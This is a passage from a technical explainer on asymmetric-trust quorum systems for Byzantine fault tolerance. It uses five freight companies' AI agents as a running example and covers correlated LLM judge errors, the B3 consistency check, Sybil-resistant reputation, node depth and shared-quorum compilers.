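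*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) made a similar correction for 130 models. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement would make good models look alike even if their errors were independent. After removing this effect and comparing only models from different developers, the paper still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

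The closest match to checking entries comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly in 91 to 93% of 400 cases. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always failed together. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

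n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.41

So the three judges gave about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models, with two prompt styles each, had a correlation of 0.21 and gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Choosing frontier models from different companies barely helped. Their errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one, but mixing strong and weak models doesn't necessarily improve the vote, because the weak ones make many more mistakes. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.83 independent ones, yet its majority was right in 91.5% of cases, while the three frontier models reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number of independent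 judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Fail-prone sets should reflect how often two agents are wrong together. Two judges that each err 8% of the time, independently, would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. The three frontier judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent, which at that error rate means about 5% of cases. If two freight agents approved false customs entries together that often, no other developer could reasonably leave the pair out of its fail-prone sets.

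The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some of that correlation probably comes from events that surprised everyone. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a much lower correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, but used only 62 questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some wrong answers on difficult science questions, and that each gave those answers consistently when asked again. Its sample of 46 questions was too small to rule out chance.

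So a different company name on the base model is weak evidence of independence, and a published correlation may not hold for freight. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. The five developers could test all their agents on the same few hundred old customs entries, for which the correct answers are known, and count how often both agents in each pair approve the same bad entry.

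### What reputation scores and weighted votes leave out

Writing down fail-prone sets is laborious, so many systems give each peer a weight instead. A node acts once the total weight of the peers supporting an entry reaches a threshold. Weights are easier to maintain, but they can't express some opinions about whom to trust.

Agent 3 in Cachin and Tackmann's example holds an opinion that no choice of weights can express. It accepts {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5} as quorums, so the weights in each would have to reach the threshold. It rejects {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, because the first leaves out the whole pair {4, 5} and the second leaves out {1, 2}, so the weights in each would have to fall short. But the two accepted groups together contain the same nodes as the two rejected ones, with 1, 2, 4 and 5 appearing once and 3 appearing twice. Both pairs of groups therefore have the same total weight,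 which can't be both at least twice the threshold and less than that. Weights can't capture agent 3's opinion because it is about which nodes fail together, and a weight describes only how much one node counts.

Reputation scores have the same limitation and others of their own. EigenTrust, a well-known method, combines participants' ratings of one another into a single global score for each. This discards the differences of opinion that asymmetric trust is meant to keep. If A has good reason to worry about the hosting company and B doesn't, a shared score for D can't suit both. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) adds that such methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address an operator who replaces an agent's code, or an agent that behaves differently from one subject to another. A haulier's agent could earn an excellent score on pallet collections and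 then start making poor decisions after a model update.

Scores are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities, which vouch for one another until the agent looks popular. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) limits the harm by giving each new identity only a minimum weight, so the influence of m false identities is roughly proportional to m times that minimum. But the limit applies to each identity, and identities are nearly free. If the minimum were 0.01 of a full vote, for example, a thousand false identities would have as much influence as ten members with a full vote each. The proposal therefore also includes registration costs for operators and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

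*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a system that makes it harder to build a false reputation. Both parties must sign the record of an interaction, and the system penalizes an agent whose endorsements come from fewer than three different fields of business. It also checks for suspicious overlap among endorsers, and an operator that registers an agent again keeps its bad record. Nobody yet knows how well the chosen thresholds hold up against a determined attacker.

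Fail-prone sets have a different weakness, which is that they don't record how likely nodes are to fail together. A developer can only put a pair in the same set or leave it out, whether the estimated chance of joint failure is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The sets also don't update automatically. If E's node misses its deadlines for a month, a reputation score will drop, but A's fail-prone sets stay the same until somebody edits them.

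The freight group could use both, with developers using scores and incident records to decide when to reconsider their lists. Letting a score automatically rewrite a node's list would be risky because any edit changes that node's quorums, which may then no longer overlap properly with those of the other four nodes.

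## Checking that the agents' trust choices fit together

Before starting the freight nodes, the developers need to confirm that the nodes' quorums overlap enough to keep the five copies of the record consistent. This check uses only the fail-prone sets, so the developers can run it before writing any protocol code.

### When all nodes share one list

Suppose first that every node uses the same fail-prone sets. One quorum leaves out the set F_1, another leaves out F_2, and the two quorums share every node that is in neither set. If all the shared nodes fit inside a third fail-prone set, F_3, they may all be faulty at once and support conflicting entries. The Q3 condition rules this out by requiring that no three fail-prone sets cover the whole group, P:

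F_1 ∪ F_2 ∪ F_3 ≠ P

If any f of n nodes may fail, three fail-prone sets cover up to 3f nodes, so Q3 becomes n > 3f. But Q3 also applies when the sets differ in size. Suppose all five developers agree that D and E may fail together, and that otherwise only one node fails at a time. Their fail-prone sets are {D, E}, {A}, {B} and {C}. No three of these cover more than four nodes, so Q3 holds. The group can therefore continue with A, B and C if D and E fail, even though five nodes can't tolerate an arbitrary pair of faults.

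### When the lists differ

With asymmetric trust, the developers have to compare the lists of every two nodes, i and j. Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues (2007), in *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust*, gave the condition for this, B3:

F_i ∪ F_j ∪ F_ij ≠ P

F_i is any fail-prone set of i, and F_j is any fail-prone set of j. F_ij is any group of nodes that both i and j believe may fail together, so it must fit inside one of i's fail-prone sets and one of j's. The condition also applies when i and j are the same node, in which case it is Q3 for that node's own list.

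The third set must be one that both nodes allow for, because the theory guarantees matching results only for nodes whose assumptions held. If C is faulty and B did not allow for that, B has no guarantee, so the check can skip that case.

If every developer trusts their own node, most pairs need no calculation. F_ij then contains neither i nor j, so the three sets can cover every node only if F_i contains j and F_j contains i. Two nodes can therefore clash only if each one's list allows for the other's failure. There is also no need to check a node's list against itself, since none of its sets contains that node.

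B3 is easier to satisfy than Q3 on a merged list of everyone's fail-prone sets, because Q3 would then test three sets from three different nodes, while B3 compares only two nodes at a time. Damgård and colleagues give an example with three nodes, where A suspects only B, B suspects only C, and C suspects only A. The merged list {A}, {B}, {C} covers every node, so Q3 fails. But the lists of A and B contain only {B} and {C}, with no suspect in common, so A remains uncovered. The other two pairs work the same way, so the group passes B3.

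The gain is smaller than it looks. If B is faulty, A's and C's records aren't guaranteed to match, because A allowed for that failure but C didn't. Passing B3 means that suitable quorums exist, but what the group can still do after a particular failure depends on how far its correct nodes can rely on one another, which depth measures.

### Why no other choice of quorums helps

Cachin and Tackmann proved that compatible quorums exist exactly when B3 holds. Compatible quorums have two properties:

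- **Availability:** for each of its fail-prone sets, a node has a quorum that contains no member of that set, so those failures can't stop it.
- **Consistency:** if Q_i is a quorum of i and Q_j is a quorum of j, the nodes they share don't all fit inside any group F_ij that both i and j believe may fail together.

Suppose B3 holds, and let each node use the complements of its fail-prone sets as quorums. Availability is immediate. For consistency, take any quorum of i, any quorum of j, and any F_ij. The quorums are the complements of some F_i and F_j. By B3, at least one node is outside F_i, F_j and F_ij. That node is in both quorums but not in F_ij, so the quorums' overlap isn't contained in F_ij.

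Now suppose B3 fails, so that some F_i, F_j and F_ij together contain every node. Availability requires i to have a quorum that avoids F_i, and j to have one that avoids F_j. Any node in both quorums is outside F_i and F_j, so it must be in F_ij. Under both i's and j's assumptions, then, all the nodes that the two quorums share may be faulty at once. This holds however the developers choose the quorums.

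Papers word the consistency condition differently. Cachin and Tackmann's wording requires a shared node that both i and j assume to be correct, while Zanolini (2023), in *Asymmetric Trust in Distributed Systems*, requires one that either of them assumes to be correct. Both use the same formula, which concerns groups of nodes rather than individual ones. It holds if at least one of i and j rules out that the whole overlap between their quorums fails together. For example, with four nodes and one possible fault, either of the two nodes that two quorums share may be faulty, but nobody expects both to be. A program can therefore check each pair of quorums and reject any overlap that fits inside both a fail-prone set of i and a fail-prone set of j.

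Some weaker services work without B3. Suppose A allows for B or C failing, B allows for A or C failing, and C suspects nobody. The sets {B}, {A} and {C} cover the group, so B3 fails. Damgård and colleagues show that a limited form of broadcast is still possible. A and B send their messages directly to everyone, while C sends its messages to A, who passes them on to B. But this works only because the definition promises so little. If A alters C's message on the way, the broadcast still counts as correct, since C had not allowed for any fault. Few companies would accept that. If C's messages have to reach every node that foresaw the fault, whatever C itself assumed, B3 becomes both necessary and sufficient. (This result is for a synchronous network without a shared directory of signing keys.)

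### The five agents pass, but one edit breaks the group

In Cachin and Tackmann's example, agents 1, 2 and 4 each allow for any one other agent failing. Agent 3 allows for one of agents 1 and 2 failing together with one of agents 4 and 5. Agent 5 allows only for agents 2 and 4 failing.

Counting is enough to check nine of the ten pairs of agents. For any two of agents 1, 2 and 4, the three sets have one member each, so they cover at most three of the five agents. When one of those agents is paired with agent 3 or agent 5, the sets have one, two and one members, so they cover at most four. For agents 3 and 5, all three sets can have two members, so counting isn't enough. But agent 5 never allows for agent 3's failure, and agent 3 trusts itself, so none of the three sets contains agent 3, and the example passes.

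Now suppose agent 5's developer becomes more worried about agents 1 and 2, and allows for both of them failing along with either 3 or 4. Its fail-prone sets become {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, and its quorums shrink to {4, 5} and {3, 5}. Agent 3 can still act on matching messages from {2, 3, 4}. This quorum shares only agent 4 with {4, 5}, and agents 3 and 5 both allow for agent 4 being faulty. B3 fails because these three sets cover everyone:

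{1, 5} ∪ {1, 2, 3} ∪ {4} = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

Agent 4 can now split the record. Suppose two companies claim the last inspection slot, and agents 2 and 3 support the first claim while agent 5 supports the second. Agent 4 tells agent 3 that it supports the first claim and tells agent 5 that it supports the second. Agents 3 and 5 then each have a full quorum, and they record different winners. This happens even though agent 4 is the only faulty agent and the other four had all allowed for its failure.

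The edit also makes agent 5's list incompatible with those of agents 1, 2 and 4. For example, agent 1's quorum {1, 2, 3, 4} shares only agent 4 with {4, 5}.

Either of the new fail-prone sets would have passed the check by itself. If agent 5 allowed only for {1, 2, 3}, its only quorum would still be {4, 5}, but it would treat agent 4 as completely reliable. An overlap of one agent is enough if either side never doubts that agent. The check fails when agent 5 doubts both 3 and 4 but will act with the support of just one of them.

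### Why three base models are too few

If the nodes' signatures depend on their agents' judgement, B3 also limits how far agents can share base models. The result below is derived from B3 and is not a published theorem.

Suppose the agents are grouped by base model and every developer allows for any one group failing together. If there are three groups, each fits inside one of every agent's fail-prone sets. Together the groups contain every agent, so the check fails. It also fails with one or two groups, for the same reason. Adding agents that use the same models doesn't help, so three hundred agents on three models fail the check just as three agents would.

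Developers might hope to avoid this by trusting their own model. An agent in X would then allow only for Y or Z failing, and an agent in Y only for X or Z. Take Y from the first agent's list, X from the second's, and Z, which both allow for:

Y ∪ X ∪ Z = P

The check fails again with two groups, because X and Y already cover every agent without a third set. If all the agents use the same model and trust that model, the check passes, but only because no agent allows for any failure, so a single crash stops every node.

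With four groups, any three leave one uncovered, so the check passes. Four is only a minimum, though. If developers also allow for one more node failing at the same time as a group, three fail-prone sets can cover three groups and three members of the fourth. Each group then needs at least four members, for a total of at least 16 nodes. Four suppliers may also form fewer than four groups, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

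If the five freight agents run on three base models, their developers can look for a fourth model or have the nodes sign only statements that don't depend on the agents' judgement.

### Who can run the check

Amores-Sesar and colleagues distinguish between known quorums, where every node knows everyone's trust assumptions, and unknown quorums, where each node knows only its own. Their example of known quorums is a trusted third party that collects the lists, checks B3 and sends everyone the combined result.

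The freight companies can do without the third party. They can sign their lists and exchange them along with their contracts. Each developer then runs the check, and anyone with the same five lists gets the same answer. The developers can compare short fingerprints of the full set to make sure no company has handed out two versions of its list.

This means telling the others whom you suspect. Damgård and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because agreeing on a single shared list would also require an open discussion. Companies may disagree, since D and E learn from A's list that a business partner doubts their hosting.

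A member can also make the check fail on purpose. If C's developer claims that A, B, D and E may all fail together, C's list conflicts with the list of any member that allows for C failing. Nobody can prove that the claim is insincere, so the contract should specify what happens to a member whose list doesn't fit with the others.

If quorums are unknown, no node can verify that they overlap. According to Amores-Sesar and colleagues, protocols for this setting commonly assume the overlap and offer no guarantees if the assumption is wrong. Asking peers for their lists doesn't solve the problem, because faulty nodes may lie about their lists, send different versions to different peers, or report lists that make B3 fail.

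Zanolini extends the theory to open networks by letting a node make assumptions about other nodes' assumptions as well as about their failures. A node names groups of peers and assumes that every member of at least one group works correctly and has made correct assumptions. This lets two nodes have overlapping quorums even if they know no third node in common. The drawback is that each node depends on the assumptions of peers whose lists it may never have seen.

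### How much computation it takes

The check is quick if the developers have written out all the lists in full. With n nodes and at most m quorums per node, there are about n²/2 pairs of nodes, each with up to m² pairs of quorums. A program compares the overlap of each pair of quorums with up to 2m fail-prone sets, so it makes at most about n²m³ comparisons. The five-agent example has only 112 pairs of quorums from different agents. After someone edits a node's list, the program only has to repeat the comparisons that involve that node.

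The lists can become too long, however. A rule such as "any 13 of 40 nodes may fail" stands for about 12 billion fail-prone sets. If everyone uses the same kind of rule, the developers can replace the list with a formula like n > 3f, but this may not be possible with a mixture of rules.

Checking is harder in systems like Stellar, a payment network where quorums depend on many nodes' choices. Each node names "slices", groups of nodes that can convince it. A quorum is any set of nodes that contains a slice for each of its members. *Complexity of the quorum intersection property of the Federated Byzantine Agreement System* (Lachowski, 2019) proves that deciding whether a system has two quorums with no node in common is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly verify such a pair once they have it, but no known method always finds one quickly. The problem remains NP-complete even if each node has at most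 two slices and each slice has at most two nodes. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) proves the same for another restricted class of these systems.

With 50 nodes, an exhaustive search would examine more than 10¹⁵ sets. Lachowski describes a search that skips branches containing no quorum, which helps if the system has few quorums but not if it has very many.

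Lachowski also suggests easily checked configuration rules that guarantee that quorums overlap. The nodes' choices must all lead, directly or through others, to one core group, and each node must require more than half of the nodes in its own group. Even under these rules, a faulty node can still equivocate if it is the only node in the overlap.

### Repairing a failed check

Suppose A's developer allows for the hosting company and the shared base model failing together, so A's fail-prone sets are {B, D, E} and {C, E}. The other four developers each allow for any one other node failing. A can then act on messages from {A, C}, and B can act on messages from {B, C, D, E}. These two quorums share only C, and both A and B allow for C being faulty, so their lists clash. A's list clashes with those of D and E for the same reason.

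The developers have several ways to fix this:

| Repair | What it costs |
|---|---|
| A stops allowing for both problems at once and returns to {D, E}, {B, D}, {C, E} | A has no guarantee if B, D and E do fail together |
| A treats C as completely reliable and keeps only {B, D, E} | A has no guarantee if C is faulty, and stops whenever C stops |
| B, D and E treat C as completely reliable | The same risk moves to B, D and E |
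| The group admits a sixth company, and each developer allows for its node failing, but only by itself | B, C, D and E must now wait for five nodes instead of four |

Adding a sixth company is the only repair that lets everyone keep their existing suspicions. It works because A's smallest quorum becomes A, C and the newcomer, which shares with B's quorum two nodes that nobody expects to fail together. The repair no longer works if the newcomer rents servers from C.

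Similar problems arise when two groups that have each passed the check want to merge. For example, the freight group might want to share a record with a group of port operators it hardly knows. With Zanolini's method, the developers don't have to judge every stranger individually. Each group works out which sets of its members it could lose while still leaving some correct nodes with accurate assumptions and quorums among themselves. The other group then uses those sets as its assumptions about that group's members. Zanolini proves that these sets satisfy Q3 if the original group satisfied B3. However, A's developer gives up having a separate opinion about any particular port operator.

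In Senn and Cachin's grid, the check never fails because the lists that nodes can choose from always fit together. If a node's chosen attribute has k values, the node tolerates the failure of all nodes at fewer than k/3 of those values, plus fewer than a sixth of the nodes at each remaining value. When two nodes choose the same attribute, any three fail-prone sets leave at least one value where each set contains fewer than a sixth of the nodes. Together they contain less than half of the nodes at that value, so they can't cover the whole group. Senn and Cachin prove the same for nodes that choose different attributes by counting how much the sets must overlap.

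An attribute with only three values is useless here for much the same reason that three base models are too few. The node can allow for the loss of fewer than a third of the whole groups, and with three values, and so three groups, that means none.

One of Senn and Cachin's examples has 28 nodes, one for each combination of four operating systems and seven locations. A node that chooses operating system allows for ten failures: all seven nodes on one system and one node on each of the other three. The ordinary one-third rule allows for nine. A node that chooses location allows for only eight, so the ordinary rule would be better for that node. In grids with the same number of values for each attribute, the share of nodes that may fail approaches four-ninths as the grid grows. The smallest such grid has 16 nodes and allows for only four failures, compared with five under the one-third rule.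 Senn and Cachin find that, after some fine-tuning, the design starts to be useful at about 25 nodes.

A developer who uses the grid can't name individual suspects. A's developer could choose hosting company as the attribute, but couldn't add a private doubt about the warehouse. Everyone also has to know each node's attribute values.

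## Working out which failures the group survives

Even if the group passes B3, some correct nodes may be unable to use the record after a particular combination of nodes fails. This can happen when a few developers allowed for that combination and others never considered it. The group can work out the consequences beforehand by going through the possible combinations one at a time.

### Correct nodes with the wrong friends

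Cachin and Tackmann sort correct nodes by whether each node's assumptions about failures held. A correct node is wise if all the faulty nodes fit inside one of its fail-prone sets, and naive if they don't. A naive node still follows the protocol correctly, but it may have what they call the "wrong friends".

The labels depend on which nodes fail. In the five-agent example, if agents 2 and 4 are faulty, agents 3 and 5 are wise because both list that pair. Agent 1 is naive because it never allowed for two failures at once. If only agent 1 is faulty, agent 5 is the naive one, since it considered agent 1 completely reliable. No node can tell whether it is wise or naive, because none knows which nodes are faulty. Under symmetric trust, the distinction isn't needed because the correct nodes are either all wise or all naive.

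A naive node can mislead a wise one even though both follow the protocol. Cachin and Tackmann show this with a register whose writer and reader each wait to hear from one of their own quorums. Their example uses abstract values, but the register could equally hold a spending limit.

Suppose agents 2 and 4 are faulty, and every agent holds version 6 of the limit, which is $20,000. Agent 1 lowers it to $10,000 and sends out version 7. Agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 confirm that they have stored it. They are a quorum for agent 1, so it treats the write as finished, although its message to agent 3 is still on the way. Agent 3 now reads the limit. It still has version 6, and agents 2 and 4, which lied about storing version 7, also send version 6. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are a quorum for agent 3, so it accepts $20,000 as the current limit.

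Signatures don't prevent this, because agent 1 did sign version 6. They do stop faulty nodes from fooling readers, even naive ones, with a limit that agent 1 never set.

The same error can occur when agent 3 writes and agent 1 reads. If agent 3 gets its confirmations from agents 2, 3 and 4, agent 1 can later read the old value from agents 1, 2, 4 and 5. In both cases, the two quorums share only agents 2 and 4, the faulty agents. B3 permits this overlap because it rules out only overlaps that both nodes believed might fail together, and agent 1 never believed that about agents 2 and 4. The register therefore guarantees up-to-date values only if the writer and the reader are both wise. When agent 3 was the reader, it got an outdated limit even though its developer had foreseen this failure, because agent 1's developer had not.

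### How many steps a node can rely on others

Since a node's results depend on its peers' assumptions as well as its own, the developers need to know which nodes can rely on one another. The best case is a guild, a set of wise nodes that contains a quorum for each of its members, so no member has to wait for a node outside it. If agent 4 fails, agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 form a guild. Agents 1 and 2 can use the quorum {1, 2, 3, 5}, and agents 3 and 5 can use {1, 3, 5}.

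Many failures leave some wise nodes but no guild. To describe these cases, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025), in *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust*, introduced depth, which has a recursive definition:

- Every correct node has depth 0.
- A correct node has depth d, for d of 1 or more, if it has a quorum whose members all have depth d − 1 or more.

A node of depth 1 has a quorum of correct nodes, which makes it wise. A node of depth 2 has a quorum of wise nodes, and each greater depth is defined the same way. A node's depth usually means the largest number that applies to it. For members of a guild, the chain of quorums never ends, so their depth is infinite.

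Depth can be found by elimination, starting with all the correct nodes. Each round removes every node that has no quorum among the nodes present at the start of that round. A node's depth is the number of rounds it survives. If a round removes no nodes and some remain, those nodes are a guild.

If agent 1 fails, the correct agents are 2, 3, 4 and 5. In round 1, agent 5 drops out because its only quorum contains agent 1. In round 2, agents 2 and 4 drop out because each needed all four correct agents. Agent 3 stays because its quorum {2, 3, 4} was still complete at the start of the round. In round 3, agent 3 drops out too.

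The same procedure gives the depths for every failure that leaves at least one wise agent:

| Faulty | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | ∞ | – | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 4 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | – | ∞ |
| 5 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | – |
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
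| 1 and 5 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | – |

Any other pair of faults, or any three, leaves every correct agent at depth 0.

Agents 1, 2 and 4 each allowed for any one other agent failing, but they are much worse off if agent 3 fails than if agent 5 does. They wait for four nodes, so after one failure they need every survivor. If agent 3 fails, the survivors include agent 5, which can't act without agents 1 and 3 because its list requires both. Its developer's complete trust in those two therefore weakens every agent that depends on agent 5.

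Agent 5's developer can fix half of this. Adding {1} to its list gives agent 5 the extra quorum {2, 3, 4, 5}. The lists still pass B3, and agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 now form a guild if agent 1 fails. But adding {3} as well would make B3 fail, because agent 3 allows for {1, 5} and both agents allow for {2, 4}:

{1, 5} ∪ {3} ∪ {2, 4} = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

So unless agent 3's list also changes, the developer can allow for agent 3 failing only by no longer allowing for agents 2 and 4 failing together.

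The freight group has a similar problem if only A's developer allows for D and E failing together, and the other four each allow for any one other node failing. If D and E fail, A has the correct quorum {A, B, C} and is wise, but B and C each need four nodes and are naive. A has depth 1, which isn't enough to maintain an ordered log.

With five nodes, there are only 31 possible sets of faulty nodes, so a program can check them all instantly. The number doubles with each additional node, so a large group would have to focus on the failures it considers realistic.

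### What each depth allows

Nothing is possible at depth 0. For the services that the freight group might use, the known requirements are:

| Service | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Lowest depth with a known asymmetric protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent broadcast | Works | Works | 1 |
| Reliable broadcast | Impossible for quorum-based protocols | Open | 3 |
| Asynchronous consensus | No known protocol | No known protocol | 10 |

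In each case the guarantee covers only nodes that have at least the stated depth.

Consistent broadcast requires so little because a node needs its peers only to confirm the sender's message, which naive peers can do as well as wise ones. Any two wise nodes have quorums that share a correct node, so they can't accept different messages.

In reliable broadcast, nodes must also react to what their peers have received. Those peers may be waiting for quorums of their own, and a naive peer may wait forever.

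Earlier work had shown that reliable broadcast and consensus require quorums to overlap and to be available. In *Quorum Subsumption for Heterogeneous Quorum Systems*, Li, Chan and Lesani (2023) proved, in a slightly different model, that these two properties aren't sufficient. They added a third condition, quorum subsumption, and gave protocols that work when all three hold. According to Amores-Sesar and colleagues, this combined requirement is very similar to having a guild. The concept of depth made it possible to ask whether a weaker requirement would be enough.

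Their proof that depth 1 is too little uses six nodes:

| Node | Quorums |
|---|---|
| U and V | {W, X} and {X, Y, Z} |
| W, Y and Z | {W, Y, Z} |
| X | {X, Y, Z} |

These quorums pass B3, even though U and V leave themselves out of their own quorums. Suppose Y and Z are faulty. W and X are correct but naive, because the only quorum each has contains both faulty nodes. U and V have the quorum {W, X}, whose members are both correct, so they have depth 1.

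In a run where every node behaves properly and Y broadcasts a message, V accepts it. The proof considers a version of this run in which V receives messages only from X, Y and Z. The faulty nodes, Y and Z, can recreate that situation for V alone by sending X and V exactly the messages they would have sent in the proper run and sending nothing to anyone else.

X listens only to its own quorum, so it behaves as before. V receives the same messages as before and accepts. W is waiting for Y and Z, receives nothing from them and never starts. U is stuck because {W, X} is missing W and {X, Y, Z} is missing Y and Z. V has accepted a message that U will never accept, although both have depth 1.

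The proof applies to quorum-based protocols, in which a node ignores everyone outside its quorums except the original sender. It also assumes that nodes can't pass on signed messages as evidence. Signatures would make a difference in this example because V could show U signed confirmations from X, Y and Z, which are a quorum for both U and V, but the definition forbids U from listening to V. The proof doesn't establish whether forwarded signatures would make depth 1 sufficient in general.

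Amores-Sesar and colleagues also give a reliable broadcast protocol for depth 3, but leave the depth 2 case open. For consensus, their theorem requires depth 10, although the paper's conclusion says 9. The required depth is high because the protocol has many stages. Each time a node waits for a quorum of peers that have completed the previous stage, the guarantee applies only to nodes one level deeper.

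In any group of fewer than 12 nodes, such as the freight companies, a node with the depth of at least 10 that this consensus protocol requires is always in a guild. A node can have a depth of exactly 10 only if there are also correct nodes at every depth from 0 to 9. Otherwise some round of the elimination would have removed nobody, and the remaining nodes would be a guild. That makes 11 correct nodes, plus at least one faulty node to cause the problem.

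### Whether separate opinions are worth having

Two results cast doubt on the point of keeping separate trust assumptions while the protocol runs. Both come from the researchers who introduced depth.

The 2025 result concerns failures that leave a guild. Amores-Sesar and colleagues take every guild that could remain after some failure, and put the nodes outside it into a fail-prone set. This gives a single list that all nodes can share, and it satisfies Q3 if the original lists satisfied B3. (These are the same sets that Zanolini uses to merge two groups.)

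In the five-agent example, the shared fail-prone sets are {2}, {4} and {5}, because those are the failures that leave a guild. The quorums are the groups of four that include both agent 1 and agent 3. The shared list covers every failure that leaves a guild under the original lists. In these cases, wise nodes lose nothing by using the shared list, and any naive nodes benefit because it allows for the failure that their own lists missed.

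Constructing the shared list can take a lot of computation, but this is a weak objection because earlier consensus protocols for asymmetric trust, which needed a guild, already had to construct the same list. Their shared random coin relied entirely on it.

According to Amores-Sesar and colleagues, Senn and Cachin had already shown that asymmetric trust is unnecessary if nodes can only crash. The new protocols for depths 3 and 10 were meant to preserve the case for asymmetric trust under Byzantine faults by removing the need for a guild. In July 2026, the same researchers published *Symmetry all the way down*, which removed most of that remaining case. It proves that for any lists that pass B3, one shared set of quorums works after every failure that leaves at least one node with depth 2.

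They prove this with a compiler, here meaning a procedure that turns the separate quorums into shared ones. In each quorum of each node, it replaces every member with one of that member's own quorums. All the nodes in the chosen quorums together form one shared quorum. The compiler repeats this for every possible choice of members' quorums.

Agent 3's quorum {2, 3, 4} is a good one to start with:

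| Member | Replaced with |
|---|---|
| 2 | {2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} |
| 4 | {2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Combined | {2, 3, 4, 5} |

Replacing agent 1 in agent 5's quorum {1, 3, 5} with {1, 2, 3, 5} produces {1, 2, 3, 5}, and replacing it with {1, 3, 4, 5} produces {1, 3, 4, 5}. Agent 3's quorum {1, 3, 4} can produce {1, 2, 3, 4}.

Every combination produces a group that includes agent 3. The only original quorum without it is {1, 2, 4, 5}, and replacing agent 5 there adds agent 3, because agent 5's only quorum is {1, 3, 5}. Every combination also produces a group of at least four agents, because every original quorum contains agent 1, 2 or 4, and each of those needs four. The shared rule is therefore any four of the five agents, as long as agent 3 is one of them.

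This is slightly better than the 2025 construction, which also required agent 1. If agent 1 fails, agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 can use the compiled rule to run any ordinary consensus protocol. Agent 5 also gets a result, even though it is naive and its own quorum has stopped working. So depth 2 is enough if nodes may adopt shared quorums. It is still not known whether a protocol in which each node keeps its own quorums can achieve reliable broadcast at depth 2.

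To prove that the compiler works, suppose a node has depth 2, so that one of its quorums, G, consists entirely of wise nodes. Every original quorum overlaps G, so it contains a wise node. When the compiler expands an original quorum into a shared quorum, it includes a full quorum of that wise node. Any two shared quorums therefore contain full quorums of two wise nodes, and those quorums have a correct node in common. The compiler also produces a shared quorum with no faulty members by replacing each member of G with a quorum of correct nodes.

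A node can test whether a set of matching messages is enough without constructing all these combinations. It first keeps only the senders that have a quorum of their own among all the senders, then checks whether those it kept include a full quorum of any node. This takes at most 2n checks of the original kind, or ten for five agents. With messages from agents 1, 2, 4 and 5, for example, the node drops agent 5 because agent 3 is missing. The remaining agents, 1, 2 and 4, don't include a full quorum of any node, so the messages aren't enough.

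### Comparing the compiled rule with plain four-of-five

The five developers could have ignored their separate suspicions and let any four nodes form a quorum. Under this rule, the group survives any single fault, including a failure of agent 3:

| Faulty | Each agent keeps its own quorums | Compiled rule | Any four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 5 | All services | All services | All services |
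| 1 | Consistent broadcast for 2, 3 and 4 | All services | All services |
| 3 | Consistent broadcast for 1, 2 and 4 | No progress | All services |
| 2 and 4 | Consistent broadcast for 3 and 5 | No progress | No progress |
| 1 and 4, 1 and 5, or 2 and 5 | Consistent broadcast for 3 | No progress | No progress |

For reliable broadcast and consensus, the plain four-of-five rule is better than the compiled one. The compiler only has to cover failures that leave a node with depth 2, and the failure of agent 3 isn't one of them. The compiler also makes every agent depend completely on agent 3, as agent 5 already does.

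Amores-Sesar and colleagues make a similar comparison for a different group of five. One member can act with the support of just one peer, so it stays wise even if the other three members fail. But those three failures leave that member with depth 1 and its peer with depth 0. A four-of-five rule covers the failure of any one member, including the two cases that leave depth 2 in that group.

A plain threshold isn't the best shared rule for every group, however. If D and E failed together, a threshold would stop the freight group, while a shared list that allows for that pair would let it continue. So although nodes can often run the protocol without separate lists, the developers still need to consider which nodes might fail together.

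### What the separate lists are still good for

The compiler needs every node's quorums as input. For an open network where each node knows only its own, Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that a suitable shared system exists but leave open whether the nodes can construct it, since faulty nodes may lie about their lists. This is a good reason to keep separate assumptions in systems like Stellar. That reason doesn't apply to the freight group, whose developers know one another's lists and can run the compiler before they start.

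Separate quorums also have an advantage for tasks that need only depth 1, because a shared list can't always match them. In Damgård and colleagues' three-node example, A suspects only B, B suspects only C and C suspects only A. Whichever single node fails, one of the others still has depth 1. A shared system that covered all three failures would need the quorums {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, but any two of these share only one node, which may be the faulty one. A quorum of one wouldn't help, because every other quorum would have to include that node, and its failure would stop them all.

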